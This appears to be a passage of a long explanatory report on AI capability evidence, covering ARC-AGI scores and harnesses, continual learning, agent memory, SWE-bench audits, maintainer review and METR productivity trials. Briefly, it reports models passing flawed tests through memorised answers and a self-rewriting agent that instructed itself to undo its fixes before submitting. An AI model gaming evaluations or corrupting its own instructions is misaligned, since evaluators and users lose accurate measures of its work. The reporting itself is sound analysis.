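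Scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025 the publicly released o3 scored 53% on the first version and 3% on the second, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats scores below 5% as probably noise. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted this result as evidence against very near-term AGI. Eighteen months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures included in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Systems much smaller than the largest models also improved. In the foundation's annual contest, where systems run offline on limited hardware, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% this December, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

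The third version followed the same pattern in about six months. The table gives scores on hidden games. The "standard" column shows scores with the foundation's own minimal harness, and the "adapter" column shows scores with a harness suited to the provider's models.

| 2026 | Model | Standard | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
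| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figure for Fable 5.2 is slightly higher than the 79% first reported in November. Opus 4.6 had the best score of any frontier model at launch. A small image-processing network that learned which actions changed the screen had won a preview contest in 2025, which used different games and rules. At that stage, a simple method of exploration looked more promising than an LLM.

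ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. Running it on the 55 hidden games cost $26,098 with the standard harness and $18,817 with the adapter, or about $475 and $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game solved, so people cost far less per game.

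### What changed between failure and success

More pretraining was not enough for language models to do well on the first version of ARC-AGI. Four years of it raised the GPT models' scores from 0% to 5%, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that even the base LLMs of March 2026, which answer without a chain of thought, did poorly on that version.

Scores first jumped with models that reason at length before answering. Giving these models more computing for reasoning helps, but the returns diminish: o3 needed 172 times as much to gain 12 percentage points. A refinement loop, as ARC Prize (2025) calls it, uses computing more efficiently by having a system propose a solution, check it and revise it. This method suits the first two versions of ARC-AGI well because a program that expresses the right rule must reproduce every example output. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder,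 2026) describes a contest entry of this kind, in which several agents write and test programs separately and another inspects and revises their answers. The system uses a compressed open-weight LLM and scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the contests' public leaderboards. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary choices in design and training.

Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, so it must have contributed, but nobody outside the labs can say how much. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together.

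The effect of the harness is easier to measure, because the foundation ran the same model in two of them. On the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. An LLM is stateless, so by the next move it has lost anything else it worked out. OpenAI's adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it grows too long. The adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 percentage points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by 30. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points higher than its score on the standard harness at maximum effort. Access to its earlier work evidently mattered more than extra reasoning at each move.

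The score squares the ratio of moves, so a model that finished every level with 19% more moves than the human baseline would score about 70%. The gap therefore does not mean that Astra needed the adapter to solve 30% of the games. Astra may have lost some of the missing points through wasted moves, such as repeating an experiment whose result it had not written down.

Constantin's title also overstates the harness's effect. The scores in the table rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September on the standard harness, so the adapter did not cause that increase. Better memory also helped a weaker model less. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes giving GPT-5.6 Sol the same two aids, retained reasoning and condensed records. Sol had scored 7.8% on the hidden games and 13.3% on the easier public ones, so tripling either score would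 give at most 40%.

A more elaborate harness can do more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had unchanged models write each game's rules as a program, test it against past observations and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%. But these were the public games, which anyone can study, and the method reran low-scoring games and kept the better result.

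The foundation distrusts such harnesses because of its own experiment. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. This criticism applies less to OpenAI's adapter, because it preserves and condenses the model's own work and the scores come from hidden games. The foundation also expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside the models, as chain of thought did.

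### Training towards the test

A laboratory can prepare a model for hidden puzzles without seeing them. It can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, a hidden puzzle is no longer very new to the model. The foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used ARC-AGI's colour code in its reasoning, treating 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public training tasks of the first version.

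ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for. It has 110 hidden games and only 25 public ones, and the designers deliberately made the hidden games different. They consider two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. This makes it unlikely that a model could score well by recalling solutions. But a model could still be trained on thousands of other games with unstated rules, and so learn how to approach games of this sort. That would be a real ability, but a narrower one than the word "novelty" suggests.

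*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that Chollet's tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. There is good evidence of this for the first version. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch only on the puzzles, and it solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks. ARC Prize conceded, while preparing the second version, that a large fraction of the first version's tasks provided little information about general intelligence. Low scores on that version were therefore never strong evidence against LLMs.

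### Novelty after ARC-AGI-3

The general claim that LLMs cannot handle unfamiliar problems is no longer tenable. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on games it had not seen, using the standard harness, in which the testers supply no tools and the model's only memory is its own notes. This setup is close to a plain LLM, but not quite one, because the model runs in a loop and keeps notes. Chollet's narrower claim, that pretraining alone does not produce this ability, has held up.

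When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet guessed that a frontier model would need about a year to master it, depending on how much developers targeted it. In September he said that progress had been about twice as fast as he had expected and would surprise many people. His foundation does not regard the result as AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Lukas Donkers, a developer of the games, had already told Push to Talk, in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, that a perfect score would not establish AGI, but that failure would show it had not been reached. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can invent new ideas. That could be a harder standard than earlier versions set, since many people who solve the puzzles easily have never invented anything important.

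GPT-6 Astra recorded the rules of each game in a compact shorthand of its own. This shorthand served as a world model, a representation of how the surroundings change that can be used to predict the results of actions. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus calls this a vindication of his long campaign for explicit, symbolic world models. He has a point that symbols are useful, but the LLM wrote them itself, which weakens the case that a successor to LLMs must supply them through a separate component.

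The tests also leave out most of the denominator in Chollet's formula. ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a model makes in a game but not its earlier training on text and practice. A high score therefore shows that a heavily trained model can learn a new game quickly, but it is little evidence of whether the model could have become that capable with as little experience as a person has. Vakde argues that this kind of efficiency is still far from solved.

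The games are also shorter than most work and give clearer feedback. They take people a few minutes, respond exactly to every move and make it clear when a level is complete. Marcus expects many failures on open-ended tasks that lack such feedback. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wanted, even though it can infer the unstated goal of a game. The model can test a guess about a game by making a move, but a user may not notice that it has misunderstood them until much later. Its weights are also fixed, so whatever it learns about a game stays in its context or its notes.

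## Learning on the job with fixed weights

A model's notes on an ARC-AGI-3 game only have to last a few minutes, but an engineer may work on the same codebase for years and usually becomes more useful each month. A deployed LLM begins every task with the same weights, and critics now emphasize this lack of continual learning more than any other limit.

### What a senior engineer knows

In the January 2026 blog post *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, software engineer Edward Yang gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent for a command-line calculator. If the agent also builds an automated test suite, a crash reporter and telemetry (code that sends usage data back to the developers), the user will be baffled. But if the user plans to release the program, leaving out the tests would be negligent. Telemetry would be wrong in an open-source calculator that runs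 only on the user's machine, but it could make sense in a networked company tool whose users have consented. The right program depends on facts that aren't in the request, and finding them out is part of a senior engineer's job.

Telling an LLM to act like a senior engineer does not give it those facts. As Yang points out, even a senior engineer who has just joined a large company doesn't start coding at once. The table compares the ways such an engineer learns about a project with what an agent usually has.

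| What the engineer knows | How the engineer learned it | What an agent has instead |
|---|---|---|
| How the code fits together | Reviewing code and reading documents | Search tools and the files it opens during the task |
| What breaks in use | Shadowing the engineers on call; releasing features | Logs and incident reports, if somebody gives it access |
| Who the software is for and what matters this year | Talking to colleagues and partner teams | The user's request and perhaps a file of standing instructions |
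| What reviewers expect | Doing small starter tasks | Notes from earlier sessions, if the harness keeps them |

Yang sees three ways to close the gap. A person could write all the background into the prompt, but would have to do it again for every project. A more general prompt could tell the agent how to gather the background itself, though the agent might have to interview people, and general advice is less useful than specific advice. Finally, a model with continual learning could join the team as a person does, though it could learn some things, such as how a feature behaves in production, only after release. Yang expects the trend towards longer tasks to change sharply once a job needs more background than the harness can supply as the agent works.

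### Feedback that does not stick

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described the same limit from the user's side. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building LLM tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. The larger problem was that they did not get better over time. If he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed it to the model, its next suggestions improved, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. His human editors, by contrast, became very good by noticing many small things for themselves.

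Patel compares writing prompts for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing better instructions for the next one. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

Software is a partial exception, because most of the work is already text and a written summary can preserve more of it. Even so, Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation that had taken a lot of effort. The harness had condensed the session into a summary that left out the reason for the change.

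Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* turns the complaint into a dilemma for people who expect AGI soon. Laboratories pay for training environments in which models practice using a web browser or Excel. Patel argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. The first claim is too strong, since people who learn on the job still benefit from school. Patel's later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, says the laboratories are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general ability to solve problems. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are some evidence for that bet, at least in small games.

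### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes gives a theoretical reason why an LLM would not pick up continual learning from its training text. He imagines a transformer trained to predict the moves of another program as that program learns the Atari game Breakout. The program starts with random weights and changes them over a million rounds of trial and error. After training, the transformer's weights are frozen. To imitate the learning as well as the play, it would have to reproduce the effect of all the program's weight changes using only its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing its context. Byrnes thinks this is hopeless in practice because the only realistic way to get the result of a large learning algorithm is to run it, which is no longer imitation.

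The same applies to text written by people. Byrnes accepts that an LLM can write like a particular person, or like that person after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics. But he denies that it can imitate the learning that changed the person, at least in a way that would extend to years of building a field absent from the training data. He allows that a model can imitate a few steps of learning within its context. He leaves open whether a program that repeatedly gathers data and retrains an LLM would work, but the learning would then come from that program. On this argument, further training before release would not be enough, because something would have to keep changing the weights afterwards.

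In a thought experiment from the discussion below the post, developers remove everything about linear algebra from an LLM's training data, then put a textbook on the subject into its context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on the material. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the network has only a limited number of layers to work through such a sequence before it must write a token. Its own notes would not help, because they would use the same unfamiliar ideas. A human student avoids the problem because her brain changes as she studies.

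A commenter replied that the model could explain each idea to itself in simpler words and start its later steps from the explanation. Reinforcement learning could reward the explanations that turn out to help. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that chain-of-thought tokens can extend the sequence of dependent steps gives the commenter some support. The outcome therefore depends on whether trained models can write good enough explanations and not, in principle, on the number of layers. GPT-6 Astra's shorthand for the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games worked, but those rules combine familiar ideas. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes described it.

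Software engineering rarely requires inventing a new branch of mathematics. Byrnes himself thinks somebody who had read two billion lines of code could do an eight-hour programming task without learning anything new. But he expects LLMs to fail more often in unusual private codebases, which have many connected details that aren't on the internet.

### Keeping experience outside the model

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on professional work, expresses learning as an update to two things:

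(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the harness stores outside the model, e is the latest experience, and U is the update method. When the weights are fixed, only s can change.

The simplest method is to keep everything in the context. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared this with more elaborate kinds of memory. In one of their six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, and scores more if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false. They ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

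gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing, or 25%. The best result was 25.4%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it kept the full history, compared with 18.2% when it maintained its own notepad. GPT-5.4 gained about 20% with either the full history or a system that retrieved selected memories, but under 9% with a notepad or an automatically updated playbook. Agents often stuck to an early wrong belief despite feedback that contradicted it.

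A full history preserves details that a summary would lose, but the sequences in this test had only tens of problems, and months of work would overflow any current context. Harnesses therefore condense the history, which is how Patel's optimisation was undone.

Notes and files last longer, but the agent has to decide what will matter later. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes coding agents that lose a project's conventions between sessions and repeat known mistakes. *Learning to Commit* (2026) proposes giving the agent something like a new engineer's starter tasks. The agent attempts a change from the project's past, compares its attempt with what the engineers did, and records the lessons in a document. The comparison matters because an agent that reviews its own failed work without an outside check can write down the wrong lesson and then follow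 it.

Retrieval searches a larger store and puts only the relevant items into the context. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) describes a store with a card for each past change and links between related changes, which helped agents fix bugs and add features without fine-tuning. Memory can also make results worse, often because of how the system presents what it has found. In one task from *VibeMemBench* (2026), a model succeeded in all four attempts without memory, but failed all four after a memory system gave it a 334-line record of work on a different problem. Across 231 cases where memory made results worse, the system had usually found relevant history but had left out the useful fix or buried it in the transcript. For some of the longest records, deleting random lines helped almost as much as deleting lines that looked like stray instructions, so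 length caused much of the harm.

Periodic retraining changes the weights between versions of the model, not during use. It can bring a model up to date with public code and new programming tools. But a company's private reasons for its design choices will not be in the public data, so the company would need to fine-tune the model itself, and probably do so again whenever it adopted a new model. Patel also objects that his editors improved without anyone building a special training environment for each part of their job.

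### Changing the weights during use

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model as it works. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new badly damages what a network could already do. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, researchers in 1989 traced the problem to successive tasks changing the same weights.

Training a network on a new example can make it get an old one wrong, even when other weights would fit both. Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It correctly answers 2 for an old example with inputs (1, 1). A new example has inputs (1, 0) and the right answer 3. Training on the new example alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because the second input is zero. The network now answers 4 for the old example. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both examples right, but training did not lower w₂ to −1 because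 it did not include the old example.

Training on old examples along with new ones, called replay, would find those weights. Other remedies penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, or add new weights and leave the old ones alone. These methods can work well in narrow applications. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested them on five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations. They reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included plain fine-tuning. Those models predict when machines need maintenance, a far smaller job than an LLM's. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He is building agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

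For LLMs, a common way to limit the damage is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction. If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, LoRA replaces it with W + BA, where B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. Training then adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues used LoRA to train a model on material it wrote itself. The model reads a passage, writes out some of its implications, and is fine-tuned on this text. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kind of material that led to correct answers. Fine-tuning on the passage alone gave 33.5% correct answers, and adding the model's own material raised this to 47.0%. But as the model was trained on one passage after another, its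 answers about the earlier ones got worse.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues dealt with that problem more directly in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Their model has a layer with a very large number of memory slots, and each token uses only a few of them. Training on a new fact changes only the slots that the fact activates much more strongly than ordinary text does. After the model learned a set of new facts this way, its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% with LoRA and 89% with ordinary fine-tuning. The model learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods.

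Based on results like these, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that continual learning through weight changes may be closer than commonly assumed. But the results concern small models that absorb facts, and an engineer's judgement about a project involves more than facts. When a reader of Byrnes's post pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, which uses a second network to produce a LoRA correction directly from a document, Byrnes replied that this was not yet real continual learning. He reserves that term for systems that can keep building new ways of understanding on top of earlier ones.

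An agent can forget skills even when its weights are fixed. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) let a model rewrite the instructions, tools and control code of its own harness after each round of tasks. On 50 bug-fixing tasks, one method raised the success rate from 82% to 94%. After five more rounds of adding features, the success rate on the original bugs had fallen to 32%. After five rounds of writing tests, the agent could fix almost none of them, partly because its new instructions were to undo its source code changes before submitting. Using a separate harness for each kind of work should avoid that particular conflict, and separating harnesses is easier than separating skills that share the same weights.

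### Measuring improvement on one project

The experiments that most resemble weeks of work on one project replay the history of real software. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, work through up to 35 earlier tasks from a repository in chronological order before attempting a later one. The original gaps between earlier and later tasks ranged from under a day to several years. Because the repositories are public, they had to block the sites where the agent could look up the answer. With unrestricted web access, the agent solved 93% of the tasks without any memory, and with the block in place it solved 73%.

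They divided the later tasks by whether the agent usually solved or usually failed them without memory. The table gives success rates after the longest histories, which contained 13 to 35 tasks.

| Memory | Tasks usually failed | Tasks usually solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 94.0% |
| Complete records of earlier work | 39.6% | 90.0% |
| Average of five memory systems | 40.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude-Mem, the best of the five | 42.6% | 96.7% |

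If the two groups are weighted by size, the average memory system would solve about five more of the 344 tasks. Memory helped with some tasks that the agent had failed, but it also caused new failures. Chen and colleagues examined 115 cases where memory had visibly misled the agent. Most often, the agent had applied an old solution to the wrong part of the program or at the wrong stage. With complete records, the agent took about a third fewer steps, but on the harder tasks it had to process five times as much input.

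The tests in *VibeMemBench* were more favourable to memory, because each of the 111 tasks came with a piece of past experience that had already helped a reference model. When five other models received the same experience, four improved by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points and one did not change, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. When memory systems had to find useful experience for themselves, 11 of 12 combinations of model and memory system did no better than the model alone. In Asawa and colleagues' test, even the top-ranked system showed almost no gain on the software engineering task.

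Agents have scored higher on other tests, but those scores don't isolate learning. Claude Code with Opus 5 completed 47.7% of the levels in *Continual Learning Exam*, where later assignments build on earlier ones, but a model that was more skilled from the start would also get further. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) finds the same weakness in most evaluations of supposedly self-improving agents.

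So the measured gains from experience on a software project are small. Neither repository study tested the strongest commercial models, which may use their notes better. The studies also had no human engineers for comparison, so they don't show how much a person would have improved over the same 35 tasks. And the models have probably seen much of this public code in training, which makes the studies a weak test of Byrnes's prediction about private codebases.

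### New models and better notes

Software companies may be able to manage without a model that learns as a person does, because laboratories release stronger models every few months and a harness can pass a project's notes from one to the next. The results in *VibeMemBench* give this view some support. Without any memory, the open-weight model GLM-5 solved 55.0% of the tasks and its successor GLM-5.2 solved 76.8%. That gain was about nine times the 2.4 points that GLM-5 gained from being given the verified experience.

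The notes may not transfer so easily to another model, though. The same study compared how two models responded to identical records. In 64 cases a record helped one model and hurt the other, and in 61 of those it helped the model that had done worse without memory. When a team upgrades its model, notes that helped the old one may therefore hurt the new one. The same could happen under the swap reading of the placeholder argument, since a successor would inherit those notes along with the rest of the harness.

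A newer model does not necessarily learn more from experience. In Asawa and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% and the older Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4%, though their margins of error overlap slightly.

New models and good notes seem enough to keep coding agents improving at repairs and features that somebody has already specified. Premise 2 of the placeholder argument therefore remains reasonably sound, even if Byrnes is right about new fields of knowledge. Software teams can also record much of their experience in a form that does not depend on anyone's memory. If Patel had added a speed test that failed whenever someone removed his optimisation, Claude Code would have had a warning in every later session.

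Yang's calculator is a harder case, because the repository benchmarks specify the task and none tests whether the agent realised that a program needed telemetry. Only colleagues know some of that background, and some of it nobody knows until the software is in use. An agent with fixed weights could still ask the colleagues and monitor the release. It would then have to write the lesson down, find it again months later and recognise whether it applied. Misapplied lessons were the most common fault that Chen and colleagues found.

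## Software engineering benchmarks and what maintainers accept

Much software work arrives as separate requests, such as to fix a bug or add a feature, so an agent can be useful before it knows a project as well as a colleague would. Premise 2 depends on how well LLM-based agents handle such requests. For years the standard test was SWE-bench. Scores on it rose from about 2% to over 80% before its best-known version lost most of its value as a test.

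### How SWE-bench works

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues published SWE-bench in October 2023, with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or request posted on GitHub) with the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. Maintainers either merge it into the main version or send it back.

The model receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository (the project's files) from before the fix. It edits the code without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of the hidden tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others, called regression tests, pass on the old code and have to keep passing. If any test fails, the whole task counts as failed.

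One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break because its pattern for valid names ended in $. In Python, $ matches at the end of a text and also just before a final line break. The fix replaced $ with \Z, which matches only at the end. A test for this fix can submit a name with a trailing line break and check that Django rejects it, while regression tests check that ordinary names still work.

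The first experiments used the models almost as straight LLMs. A search program chose some of the project's files, and the model wrote its change in one go. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

In May 2024 the same research group showed that the setup around a model strongly affected its score. Their harness, SWE-agent, let a model search the repository, read files 100 lines at a time, edit them and run programs, and it rejected any edit that introduced a syntax error. On a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% when it wrote its change in one go, 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with SWE-agent's tools. About half of the gain came from letting the model act and see the results, and the rest from tools designed for a model instead of a person.

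Some of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them. In August 2024 it released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the top score on this version was 80.9%.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores that month. The top score had risen by only six points in half a year, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to limits in the models or faults in the tasks. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that could not guess unstated requirements would therefore have struggled to score much above 84%.

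Many of the faulty tests require details that are not in the issue. In a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a working solution that gives its function another name fails. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests check fixes for three bugs, but the task describes only one.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers during training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Given only the ID of the Django username task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the problem and the change from $ to \Z. This knowledge can help a model pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its chain of thought showed that it knew of a parameter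 from Django's release notes, which the tests required but the issue didn't mention.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, so the errors can lower or raise a score.

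These audits make a score of 80% hard to interpret, but they don't show that memorization explains the whole rise. GPT-4 Turbo had the same training in all three setups, so memorization alone cannot explain why SWE-agent's tools helped it. The causes of later gains are harder to separate, because newer models had also trained on newer data and the harnesses had changed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed" and notes that Epoch significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026.

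### Would a maintainer merge it?

In a real project, a change that passes the tests still needs a maintainer's approval. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues and 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The AI-written changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

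The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human fixes, so two maintainers can evidently disagree about the same code. METR allowed for this by treating 68% as a perfect score. If the maintainers would merge a model's changes on 34% of tasks, the model scores 34/68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than under automatic grading.

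Some rejected changes failed to fix the bug or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers accepted nearly the same share of changes from Claude Opus 4 as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's rejected changes were rejected only for their quality. This is progress that the acceptance rate doesn't show, because a reviewer can correct poor style more easily than a wrong diagnosis.

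METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit. The agents submitted once and could not respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually can, and METR thinks better prompts might remove many of the faults. But the maintainers also ignored missing tests, which they would normally have asked for, and this favoured the agents.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around whether a maintainer would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers of well-known projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. For each task, the maintainer listed blocking criteria, which a change must meet to be merged, and further criteria for quality. A solution that misses any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

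Hidden tests cover only some of the criteria. A program also checks whether the agent changed files it had no reason to touch, and an LLM judges qualities such as readability. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they have to fail, because a test that passes there cannot detect the fault.

One task shows how strict the criteria can be. The agent has to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in a program. For long warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocking criterion, so the solution scored zero, although a human reviewer might have resolved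 the problem with one comment.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, introduced larger tasks, including security fixes and performance work, from more projects. The model solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in the previous version. The prompts are deliberately incomplete, and new criteria test whether the agent is thorough. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

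| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 points |

The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from 10 points to 28, so the choice of backend appears to matter much more when the task specifies less. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a new best result of 49.1%, achieved by Fable 5.2.

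The share of solutions that a maintainer could merge must be at least as high as that score, because no solution can score above 100%. At least 49.1% of Fable's attempts therefore met every blocking criterion. If those attempts earned 80% of the available points on average, the share would be about 61%.

Cognition has a commercial interest in how people judge coding agents. It keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them, which also makes the grading hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info".

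### Developers with and without AI

Even a change that a maintainer would merge saves no time if directing and checking the agent takes the developer longer than writing the code would have. In early 2025, METR tested whether AI saves developers time. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

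METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February but considers them unreliable.

| Developers | Tasks from | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16 | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
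| 47 new developers | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. If that developer also had a task that took nine hours with AI and ten without it, AI would save 63% of the time across both tasks, but a trial that included only the second task would record a 10% saving.

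METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. But Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns against the common misreading that the update proves an 18% boost. Both new confidence intervals include no effect. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help a lot. The developers' forecasts therefore seem to have been somewhat informative.

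In a later METR survey, engineers and researchers estimated their own speedup at about two times, but the 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust such estimates. METR (2026) also questioned a survey of Anthropic's staff because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

### November 2025 and the code at Anthropic

The programmer Simon Willison dates the change in reliability to November 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. He says each model was only somewhat better than the one before. But earlier agents had written code that mostly worked and needed close attention, while the new agents did what he asked almost every time.

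As with the Tower of Hanoi, a small change in the error rate matters a lot when a job has many steps. If an agent's reliability on each step rises from 97% to 99.5%, its chance of completing 30 steps without an error rises from 40% to 86%. The user can then stop watching every step and start several jobs at once.

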